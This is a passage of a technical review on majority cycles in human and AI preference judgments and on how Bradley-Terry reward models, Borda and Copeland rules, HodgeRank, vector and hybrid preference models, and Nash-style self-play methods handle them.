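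In a large population, cycles persist only if raters fall into camps, like the three equal groups described earlier. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixtures were cyclic. That is a share of possible populations, so it would be a good estimate of how often real prompts produce cycles only if every mixture were equally likely.

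Impartial culture is generally a pessimistic assumption. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) cites a paper titled *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. The three camps must be an exception, since a large enough sample from them will almost certainly produce a cycle.

### Majority cycles in human rankings

Zhu and colleagues measured majority cycles directly. They recruited two groups of five professional designers and showed them images from four generators for commercial design tasks such as posters and logos. For each prompt, the designers compared all six pairs of the four images. They judged the images on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony, with a separate set of 80 prompts for each criterion.

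For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew random sets of four items and five raters from three older datasets. Because the number of items, the number of raters and the counting rule are the same throughout, these rates can be compared:

| Material | Sets of four with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 images | 6.0% |
| *TASTE* designs | 6.2% to 15.0%, depending on the criterion |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
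| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

Across all nine criteria, the designers' majorities formed a cycle on 84 of 720 prompts, or 11.7%. A set of four items with a cycle has one or two circular triples out of four, so between 3% and 6% of all triples were circular. The differences between criteria are less reliable, because rates of 6.2% and 15.0% represent only 5 and 12 prompts out of 80. Taken individually, four of the nine criteria had significantly fewer cycles than random rankings would produce.

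The HPSv2 figure supports the argument that agreement reduces cycles, because raters agreed most on those images. Zhu and colleagues kept only the four best of nine generators, and adding images that nearly everyone dislikes would probably lower the cycle rate further. The films fit this argument less well, since people agreed more about films than about sushi, but their pooled judgments of films formed more cycles.

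No individual designer produced a circular triple, so every majority cycle in the dataset came from pooling. Such complete consistency is suspicious, because the data contain 14,400 individual triples and an error rate of just 1% would make about 140 of them circular. The designers kept comparing images until their ranking was settled, which may have removed contradictions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how consistent they would be in an ordinary rating task.

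A low rate of cycles is evidence only against factions whose rankings combine into a cycle. Zhu and colleagues go further, arguing that the low rates rule out factions with incompatible tastes and point to a weak shared ranking plus individual noise. But if three designers ranked the images A, B, C, D and the other two ranked them D, C, B, A, the panel would be deeply divided and its pooled judgments would still never form a cycle.

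These rates come from pictures, food and films, and could differ for chatbot answers. Researchers have cyclic comparisons of text, including subsets of UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several model answers to each prompt. But they selected those subsets because they were cyclic, to test methods that can learn from cycles, so the subsets can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur.

### Cycles in AI judges

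AI models now supply many of the labels that human raters used to provide, and they contradict themselves as well. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a study of detailed answers to open-ended questions, tested three judges. They asked for each verdict three times and took the majority. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested two versions of Llama 3 on UltraFeedback. Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models which of two households or emergency patients should have priority, and their consistency scores convert to the shares of circular triples given here:

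| Study | Judge | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% | Cycles among three answers, possibly excluding some triples |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | Samples where A beats B and B beats C, but A fails to beat C |
| | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | About 2% to 5% | Circular triples as a share of all triples |

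The rates can be compared within each study but not between them. Jahan and colleagues call a triple "not testable" if B wins both of its comparisons, because the remaining comparison can't complete a cycle. If they left such triples out of the total, a judge that flipped a coin would have a rate of 33% instead of 25%. Tripathi and colleagues' rule would also count a tie between A and C as a violation. Within the studies, GPT-4o's rate was less than a third of Gemini's, and the larger Llama 3 model did better than the smaller one. All these judges are small or have since been outperformed, so the rates may not hold for the models that developers use as judges in late 2026.

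Some of these cycles may come mostly from the order in which the judge sees the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the accuracy of Gemini and Llama fell by nearly two percentage points, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gemini and Llama also produced more cycles than GPT-4o, but three models are too few to establish a link between cycles and sensitivity to order. Tripathi and colleagues varied the order to limit this effect.

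Whether cycles can form also depends on how the judge is asked. If a judge scores each answer separately and the developer compares average scores, cycles are impossible. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) examined two other ways of comparing separate scores that can produce cycles, and found that they produced a negligible number compared with asking the judge to choose between answers directly.

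Near-ties are another source of cycles. Pokharel and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found more cycles when the compared items were close in quality. Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as they added items, whereas it falls towards zero in a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than it appears, because they built the smaller sets by sampling at random from one pool, and a random subset has the same expected share of circular triples as its pool, whatever process produced the judgments.

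### Several rankings inside one model

Developers often treat cycles in a judge's preferences as mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes filtering them out as unreliable, while acknowledging that some may be genuine. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that many cycles arise from pooling. On this view, a model behaves as if it had several consistent rankings and drew one at random for each answer.

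Seven models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The prompts used four wordings and presented each pair in both orders. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

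Their mixture model gives each hidden ranking k a weight π_k, its own set of scores θ_k, and a probability α_k of answering at random:

P(A beats B) = Σ π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_A,k − θ_B,k))) ]

If the formula is applied to the rankings of the three raters from the first table, with equal weights, no random answers and very large score gaps, it gives 2/3 for every comparison in the cycle. A single model would then reproduce the Condorcet paradox.

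To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. They also fitted the mixture to human answers to the dilemmas and found three rankings, a division that a single averaged ranking would hide. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women. The next, with 26%, favors protecting law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

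The mixture doesn't explain everything. A separate test rejected a single ranking with uniform noise in nearly all 28 combinations of model and task, yet in nine of the 28 the fitted mixture contained essentially one ranking. The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which a judge with one ranking can also produce by making more errors on some pairs than on others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

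A hidden ranking also doesn't have to express a value. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city by population, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Triples involving Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% across all the cities. Population is a matter of fact, so the competing rankings here reflect confusion about one city.

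## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model do with a cycle?

A Bradley-Terry reward model turns a cycle into a ranking. The ranking reflects how often each response won overall, so it can contradict the majority on individual pairs. It can also reverse when raters see a different selection of pairs, even if nobody's preferences change.

### Matching each response's wins

Suppose every response has its own freely adjustable score. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so that the model's chance of A beating X is σ(r_A − r_X). Training looks for the scores that maximise the log-likelihood L. Raising r_A slightly makes A's recorded wins more probable and its recorded losses less probable. Each win over X adds 1 − σ(r_A − r_X) to the slope of L, and each loss to X subtracts σ(r_A − r_X). At the best scores the slope is zero, which gives

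number of A's wins = Σ σ(r_A − r_X)

with one term for every comparison involving A. The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for A. The fitted scores therefore make each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this condition back to Zermelo.

Now suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, with 100 comparisons of each pair. B and C each win 90 of their 200 comparisons, so the model gives them the same score. A wins 120 of its 200, or 60%, against two opponents with equal scores, so its score is higher than theirs by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

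| | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80 | 60 |
| B beats C | 70 | 50 |
| A beats C | 40 | 60 |
| A's total wins | 120 | 120 |
| B's total wins | 90 | 90 |
| C's total wins | 90 | 90 |

The model matches all three totals but none of the individual pairs. It predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but C wins 60% of the time.

Hamilton and colleagues explain why the fit can't detect the direction of a cycle. If 20 of A's wins over B, 20 of B's wins over C and 20 of C's wins over A become losses, each response loses 20 wins and gains 20, so its total stays the same. The results then exactly match the predicted figures in the table, which contain no cycle. Reversing another 20 results in each pair makes B beat A 60% of the time, C beat B 70% and A beat C 80%. This cycle runs in the opposite direction but produces the same scores.

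Reinforcement learning can magnify a small lead. Halpern and colleagues give the policy that results from ideal training with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β r_y)

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. A lead of 0.405 multiplies A's probability relative to C's by 1.5 if β is 1, and by about 58 if β is 10. With β at 10, a policy that started out giving the three answers equally often would end up giving A 97% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer C to A.

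### The pairs that raters see

If raters never compare A and B, the other two pairs form a chain, and the model fits them perfectly. B leads C by 0.847 and C leads A by 0.405, so the order is B, C, A. A falls from first to last, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. The model predicts that B would beat A 78% of the time, but A would actually win 80% of the time. Any of the three responses can come first, depending on which pair is left out. Without comparisons of B and C, the order is C, A, B, and without comparisons of A and C, it is A, B, C.

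The order also changes when raters see one pair less often than the others. Solving the fitting condition for different numbers of A–B comparisons gives these rankings:

| A–B comparisons for every 100 of each other pair | Ranking |
|---|---|
| More than 100 | A, C, B |
| Between 50 and 100 | A, B, C |
| Between 25 and 50 | B, A, C |
| Fewer than 25 | B, C, A |

When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to show. If preferences followed the formula exactly, the mix of pairs would affect only how precisely the developer could estimate the scores, and any mix with enough comparisons to link all the responses would give the same order.

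### Borda counting

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters see all pairs equally often, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Here, a response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. In the example, A's Borda count is 60%, and B's and C's are both 45%.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate adjustable score for each response. Under these assumptions, all responses face the same opponents equally often, if we count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. The predicted average win rate is therefore the same increasing function of the score for every response, so the fitting condition implies that a response with a higher win rate has a higher score.

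A response's average also depends on which other responses are in the set. If the example gains a near-copy of C, and raters treat it exactly like C and split evenly between the two, A and B tie for first place. With a second near-copy, B moves ahead of A, because it is credited with beating the same answer three times. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of copies may reflect the sampling process more than anyone's preferences. Weighting each response by how distinctive it is can reduce this effect, but then someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

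Borda counting also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half. Each option's average value was therefore its number, but the learned scores followed the Borda count. The Borda count ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4, because the half who find 0.9 worthless prefer nearly every other option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fit recovers the order of average values if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds.

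### Majority and unanimous preferences

Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judge voting rules by whether they satisfy axioms. If the majority's pairwise preferences form a ranking, pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to produce that ranking. Pareto optimality requires a rule to rank A above B if everybody prefers A to B.

A Bradley-Terry fit can violate majority consistency even without a cycle. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C unanimously, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. But B has seven wins in total and A has six, so the fit puts B first. This isn't obviously a mistake, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of two raters. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda counting, which ranks answers by total wins,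 favours broadly acceptable answers over those with strong but narrower support, and its critics object that this can reward blandness.

Something similar happened when Cattelan fit the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry, to a survey of 303 students who compared six universities for a semester abroad. Students preferred St. Gallen to Barcelona by 144 to 134, but the model puts Barcelona slightly ahead because Barcelona did better against some of the other universities. Both differences are well within sampling error, so the disagreement matters little here.

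A Bradley-Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality when the scores can be adjusted freely and the numbers of comparisons are equal. Reward models lose this guarantee because they compute scores from the text of a response. If the score is a weighted sum of features such as length and politeness, fitting requires the predicted winners to match the actual winners in average length and politeness, but the model doesn't have to predict the right number of wins for any particular response.

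Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that such a linear reward can violate both axioms, even with equal numbers of comparisons. To illustrate their proof, suppose responses have two features, detail and warmth. A larger group of raters values both equally, and a smaller group dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Three responses have detail and warmth of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The two groups rank them in opposite orders, and the best fit gives them evenly spaced scores, which a reward for detail alone can produce. Now suppose we add a near-copy of the last response that has slightly less detail and gains more warmth than it loses in detail. Both groups prefer the copy to the original, but the fitted reward scores it lower. Ge and colleagues also add copies of the other two responses so that the fit barely changes.

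More flexible rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can both still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. The choice of pairs also matters. For linear rewards, they recover Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the differences between paired responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, although majority consistency can still fail there.

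These proofs show that failures are possible but don't estimate how common they are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) provides some evidence from real data. On a dataset that records each rater's preferences, its alternative linear reward produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit. At least some of the Bradley-Terry fit's violations could therefore have been avoided without a more complex reward.

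Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well in practice partly because developers usually collect only one label for each pair. They prove that if every pair has exactly one label, a fit with freely adjustable scores puts first any response that beats all the others, and recovers the full ranking if the labels form one. If the labels form a three-way cycle, all three responses get equal scores.

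However, the majority in this theorem is a single rater for each pair, who may disagree with most other people. With one label per pair in the 80/70/60 example, A comes first 32% of the time, C 18% and B 14%. The remaining 36% of the time, the labels form a cycle and the scores tie. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement with the recorded labels, which may differ from the wider population's preferences.

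Developers who collect several labels per pair can take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with adjustable scores, this produces the Copeland rule, under which a response ranks higher the more rivals it beats in a majority vote. It puts A first in the example with five raters and recovers the majority's ranking whenever one exists. In the 80/70/60 cycle, however, each response wins one contest, so all three tie and A's unusually large margin over B no longer counts. Linear rewards also remain a problem, since Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on the majority winner of each pair can always satisfy Pareto optimality.

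### Measuring what the scores leave out

The method now known as HodgeRank measures how much of the data a single set of scores can explain. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) split the strengths of pairwise preferences into a part that comes from differences between scores and a cyclic part. They find the scores by least squares and use the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

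The split is easy to calculate for the log-odds of three responses. Differences between scores always cancel around a loop, so the sum around the loop must come entirely from the cyclic part. In the example the log-odds add up to 2.639, or 0.880 for each of the three pairs. Subtracting 0.880 from each leaves the part that scores can explain:

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
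| A over B | 1.386 | 0.507 | 0.880 |
| B over C | 0.847 | −0.032 | 0.880 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.474 | 0.880 |

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the original log-odds. The cyclic part accounts for 2.32 of the total 2.80, or 83%. Least squares puts C very slightly ahead of B, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit ties them, because the two methods weigh errors differently.

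Preferences can have a large cyclic part without forming a cycle. If A beat C 60% of the time instead of losing to it, the majority order would be A, B, C, but the cyclic part would still be 0.609 per pair and 40% of the total. Singh and Davidov show in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that three items with evenly spaced scores form a cycle only when the cyclic part is more than twice the gap between neighbouring scores. Below that threshold, it distorts the strengths of preferences without changing which item wins each pair.

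Sampling error also contributes to the cyclic part. With 100 independent comparisons per pair, the standard error of the 0.880 is about 0.13, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With 10, the standard error is about 0.41, and the evidence is much weaker. With a single label per pair, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so the cyclic part can't be calculated without some adjustment.

The certificate covers only the pairs that raters compared. If they never compare A and B, the data contain no loop, the cyclic part is zero, and the order B, C, A appears completely reliable. So a good fit to the available comparisons doesn't rule out a cycle involving a missing pair.

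### When one score is enough

Using a single score does little harm when cycles are rare or the preferences in them are weak. In the 80/70/60 example, predicting the majority winner of each pair matches a rater's choice 70% of the time. The best single ranking, A, B, C, matches it 63% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry scores match it 57% of the time, if a coin flip breaks the tie between B and C. But in a cycle where every majority is just 52%, predicting the majority winners is right 52% of the time and equal scores are right 50% of the time. Whichever response the policy learns to give in that cycle, only 52% of raters would prefer the one that beats it.

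Jiang and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with food. People may disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly everyone prefers anything in the second group to anything in the first. A score can separate the two groups reliably even if its order within each group means little. A policy trained with such a reward model would still learn to avoid bad answers.

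Scores also need much less data. Singh and Davidov show that the preferences among K items have K − 1 independent score differences and (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 independent cyclic components. For 100 responses, that is 99 and 4,851 respectively. When the cyclic components are small, estimating them all may add more error than it removes. Fitting is also easier without them. With freely adjustable scores, the Bradley-Terry objective is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) shows that parametric models that allow cycles lose this convexity.

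Some of the evidence supports this defence. In the panels of designers discussed earlier, between 3% and 6% of triples were circular. In the gambling experiments, the most frequent cycles came from options that differed by small steps, and AI judges produced more cycles when items were close in quality. The intransitive model in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* predicted elections, video games and joke ratings about as well as earlier multidimensional models, or slightly better than them. This result is weaker evidence for a single score because the earlier models also used several dimensions.

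Raters can still have strong preferences between answers of nearly equal quality. If they split into three equal camps, two thirds can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, even though all three answers have the same average win rate. Training can also make cycles among good answers matter more. Once a policy has learned to avoid bad answers, it mostly chooses between good ones, where the order of the scores is least reliable.

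## Which methods can learn from cyclic judgments, and what do they gain?

A model can learn a cycle if it predicts the winner of each pair directly, instead of subtracting one response's score from another's. A policy can then mix its answers so that no single answer beats the mixture more than half the time. Models that predict winners directly reproduce artificial cycles almost perfectly. On ordinary benchmarks, they usually score one or two points higher than Bradley-Terry models when researchers train all the models the same way, but none of the experiments shows that this gain comes from cycles in human judgments.

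### Predicting the winner of each pair

A general preference model estimates a function s(A, B), the log-odds that A beats B. The function has to satisfy one condition:

s(A, B) = −s(B, A)

The function s is skew-symmetric, meaning that s(B, A) = −s(A, B), so swapping the two responses swaps their chances of being preferred. Bradley-Terry also requires log-odds to add along a chain. Without that requirement, s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) can all be positive, which is a cycle.

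The most direct method is to show a language model the prompt and both responses and train it to name the better one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) does this with pairs of summaries. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out two drawbacks. The order of the responses affects the prediction, so the model may not be skew-symmetric. The model also has to read every pair separately, which means 10 readings for five responses and 4,950 for a hundred, or twice as many if the developer tries both orders.

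Zhang and colleagues instead have the language model read each response once and turn it into a short list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, response X becomes an arrow (x₁, x₂) on a plane, and

s(X, Y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

The result is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from X to Y, so swapping X and Y reverses its sign. X therefore beats any response whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from X's.

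If responses A, B and C are arrows of length 1 pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then B is 120 degrees anticlockwise from A, C from B, and A from C. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so each response beats the next 70% of the time.

Arrows can also represent cycles in which the win rates differ. In the previous section's example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. The arrows (1, 0) for A, (0, 1.386) for B and (−0.611, −0.405) for C reproduce all three rates.

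Bradley-Terry is the special case of the same formula in which every response has a vector of the form (r, 1), which makes the product r_X − r_Y. These vectors all point into the same half of the plane, so they can't surround the origin as a cycle requires.

With longer vectors, the model adds up the results from several planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough dimensions can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of preferences. In practice they use two to eight numbers per response and weight each plane according to the prompt. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, but the language model processes only a hundred texts, and each comparison takes a few multiplications.

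### Adding a cyclic part to an ordinary score

With a single plane, the vector model can't represent three answers that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. The three arrows surround the origin, but the fourth answer beats only arrows less than half a turn from its own in one direction, so it must lose to or tie with at least one of the three. Two planes are enough, because one can represent the cycle and the other the fourth answer's advantage. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any fixed number of planes, some cycles can take up all of them.

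Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each response an ordinary score as well as a vector:

s(A, B) = (r_A − r_B) + c(A, B)

Here c is the vector product. Because the vectors have a fixed length, a large enough lead in score outweighs the cyclic part, so the fourth answer can win however complicated the cycle is. The model still processes each response only once, and the extra score adds almost no computation.

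This split between scores and cycles is similar to HodgeRank's but less clean. The vector product contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues checked one trained model and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53 out of a possible 1. The "cyclic" part had therefore absorbed some of the ranking, so its size does not measure how cyclic the raters' judgments were.

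### A mixture that nothing beats

An accurate preference model doesn't determine which response a policy should give. In the 80/70/60 cycle, whichever response the policy picks, a majority prefers another. One solution from voting theory is the maximal lottery, also called the von Neumann winner, which is a random mixture of responses that no other response or mixture beats more than half the time.

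In a cycle of three, each response's weight is proportional to how far the contest between the other two departs from an even split:

| Response | Contest between the other two | Distance from 50% | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C 70% | 20 points | 1/3 |
| B | C beats A 60% | 10 points | 1/6 |
| C | A beats B 80% | 30 points | 1/2 |

To check the result, let each response compete against the mixture:

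- A wins 1/3 × 50% + 1/6 × 80% + 1/2 × 40% = 50%.
- B wins 1/3 × 20% + 1/6 × 50% + 1/2 × 70% = 50%.
- C wins 1/3 × 60% + 1/6 × 30% + 1/2 × 50% = 50%.

Each response ties with the mixture, so any other mixture of the responses also ties with it. C gets the largest share, although the Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first and B and C equal. A beats B by three times the margin by which C beats A, so the mixture must contain C three times as often as B to hold A to a 50% win rate.

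A policy that always answers A loses to C 60% of the time, while the lottery loses to any rival at most 50% of the time. This 10-point gain against the strongest rival would not show up in a direct comparison, because raters would split evenly between the lottery and "always A". Testing whether a policy has learned the lottery therefore requires finding the rival that does best against it, rather than measuring its win rate against just one other model.

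If one response beats all the others, the lottery always gives that response. Liu and colleagues prove that the lottery mixes responses exactly when no such response exists, and that the mix then includes at least three responses if no pair is tied.

### Finding the mixture through a game

Nobody can list every response a language model might write, so developers can't calculate the weights directly. Munos and colleagues instead propose a game they call Nash learning from human feedback. Two policies answer the same prompt, the preference model judges the answers, and each policy is trained to maximise its chance of winning. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Either policy can secure 50% by copying the other, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, which is the property that defines the maximal lottery. *A Survey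 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying this version of the learning problem.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single policy can play both sides of the game. The game is symmetric, so two players who start out identical and follow the same rule remain identical. The policy produces several responses to a prompt, a preference model or a person compares them, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

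The reward changes as the policy changes. In the 80/70/60 example, suppose the policy starts by giving all three responses equally often. A wins 57% of its comparisons, while B and C each win 47%, so A becomes more common. Once the policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C wins 56% and A wins 52%, so C starts to grow relative to A. When C dominates, B wins most often, and when B dominates, A does again.

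A policy can keep circling in this way. Its average over training approaches the lottery, but a developer would have to store many versions of a large model and draw one at random for each answer to use that average. Swamy and colleagues prove their main guarantee for the average, but the practical version of their algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the latest policy converge. In each round it blends the current policy with the starting policy, then favours responses that beat the blend:

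new probability of y ∝ blended probability of y × exp(η × chance that y beats the blend)

Here η is the step size. After T rounds, a standard measure of the distance to the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A stronger penalty tightens this bound but moves the equilibrium away from the maximal lottery. In the version for language models, a separate setting controls the opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes its extremes as self-play at 0 and a fixed opponent at 1.

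Later methods change what the policy is trained to maximize. Zhang and colleagues reward a response's average log-odds of winning instead of its share of wins. In the example, this shifts the target mixture slightly, to 32% A, 15% B and 53% C, which B beats 50.9% of the time. Huang and colleagues' 2026 method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, changes the weights of the hybrid model's two parts from round to round. With their preferred setting, the score has a weight of 2 and the cyclic part 0 in the first round, and the weights are 1.58 and 0.42 by the third and last round.

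### Tests on artificial cycles

Swamy and colleagues first combined three groups, each with transitive preferences over three options, in proportions that made the majority preference cyclic. Self-play found the maximal lottery almost exactly. A policy trained with a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option.

They then trained a simulated four-legged robot on a preference with no best direction. They divided the ground into eight slices and made each slice lose to the next one around the circle. Within a slice, finishing further from the centre was better. During training, the robot's finishing points moved in full circles around the centre. It covered every direction on average, as the lottery requires, but stopping training at a particular moment would have produced a robot that favoured one direction.

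Zhang and colleagues tested whether their vector model could learn cycles among written answers. They used UltraFeedback, which has AI-generated ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. By switching between these criteria, they built four datasets of cyclic preferences, with 216 to 363 items each. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The vector model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in all four datasets, while Bradley-Terry was correct on 50% to 63%.

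Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results with random guessing. A fairer benchmark is two-thirds accuracy, because even the best ranking of three responses gets one of the three links in a cycle wrong. The vector model's perfect score shows that it can represent cycles in text. However, an AI model supplied the ratings and the researchers assembled the cycles, so the score isn't evidence about people. They also drew the test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the result is weak evidence about cycles on new prompts.

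Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that beat the other three on every chosen criterion. Three of the six pairs now included this answer, and the other three formed the cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the best answer, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage faster than the vector model and was more accurate in the end. With only two numbers per response, the vector model failed to learn the cycle.

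### Ordinary benchmarks

RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 82.3% for their vector model and 74.9% for Bradley-Terry when both start from Gemma 2B, a small language model. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the averages are 91.9% and 90.6%.

Most of the gap for the small model came from a weak baseline. When Huang and colleagues trained all the models themselves, Bradley-Terry scored almost five points higher than Zhang and colleagues had reported, while vector models of the same size as before improved by less than one point. They also used RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four answers:

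| Benchmark and starting model | Bradley-Terry | Vector model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.99% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The table shows the better result from two sizes for the vector and hybrid models, but the only result for Bradley-Terry. The hybrid model leads in every row, by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

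These tests give no credit for representing cycles. An item with one better and one worse answer contains no cycle, and neither does an item with one correct answer among four, so a model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get all of them right. The part of RewardBench 2 with several equally valid answers comes closest to testing whether representing cycles helps. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid model's lead there, 74.51% to 73.53% with Llama. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 102 items, in which case the lead would be a single item.

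The ability to represent cycles might still help indirectly. If the vectors absorb contradictory training comparisons, those comparisons distort the score less. But the vectors also give the model more ways to fit an ordinary ranking, and Huang and colleagues found ranking information in them. Small design choices also change benchmark results by about as much as the gains. When Huang and colleagues let the vectors vary in length in the larger Llama-based hybrid model, its RewardBench 2 score rose by 0.58 points. A more decisive experiment would compare the hybrid model with one that has the same number of extra parameters but can represent only rankings, then have people judge the triples that the hybrid model predicts to be cyclic.

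### Win rates after training

A better preference model matters mainly if it produces a better policy. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each preference model for three rounds. They used two self-play methods: SPPO, an existing method that rewards win rates, and their own GPO, which rewards log-odds. They then tested the policies on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

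| Preference model size and method | Raw win rate: Bradley-Terry | Raw win rate: vector model | Length-controlled: Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled: vector model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% |

The vector model wins all four raw comparisons but loses all four after length correction. In the last row, its policy's answers were 65% longer than the Bradley-Terry policy's. The raw improvement is therefore weak evidence of better answers.

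Huang and colleagues' hybrid model does better on the corrected measure. With preference models built on Gemma 2B, the third-round SPPO policy reached 43.00% with the hybrid model and 40.08% with Bradley-Terry. Changing the weights between rounds raised the hybrid result to 44.75%. With preference models built on Llama 8B, however, the hybrid model and Bradley-Terry scored almost the same under SPPO, at 40.62% and 40.56%, and changing the weights added about one point.

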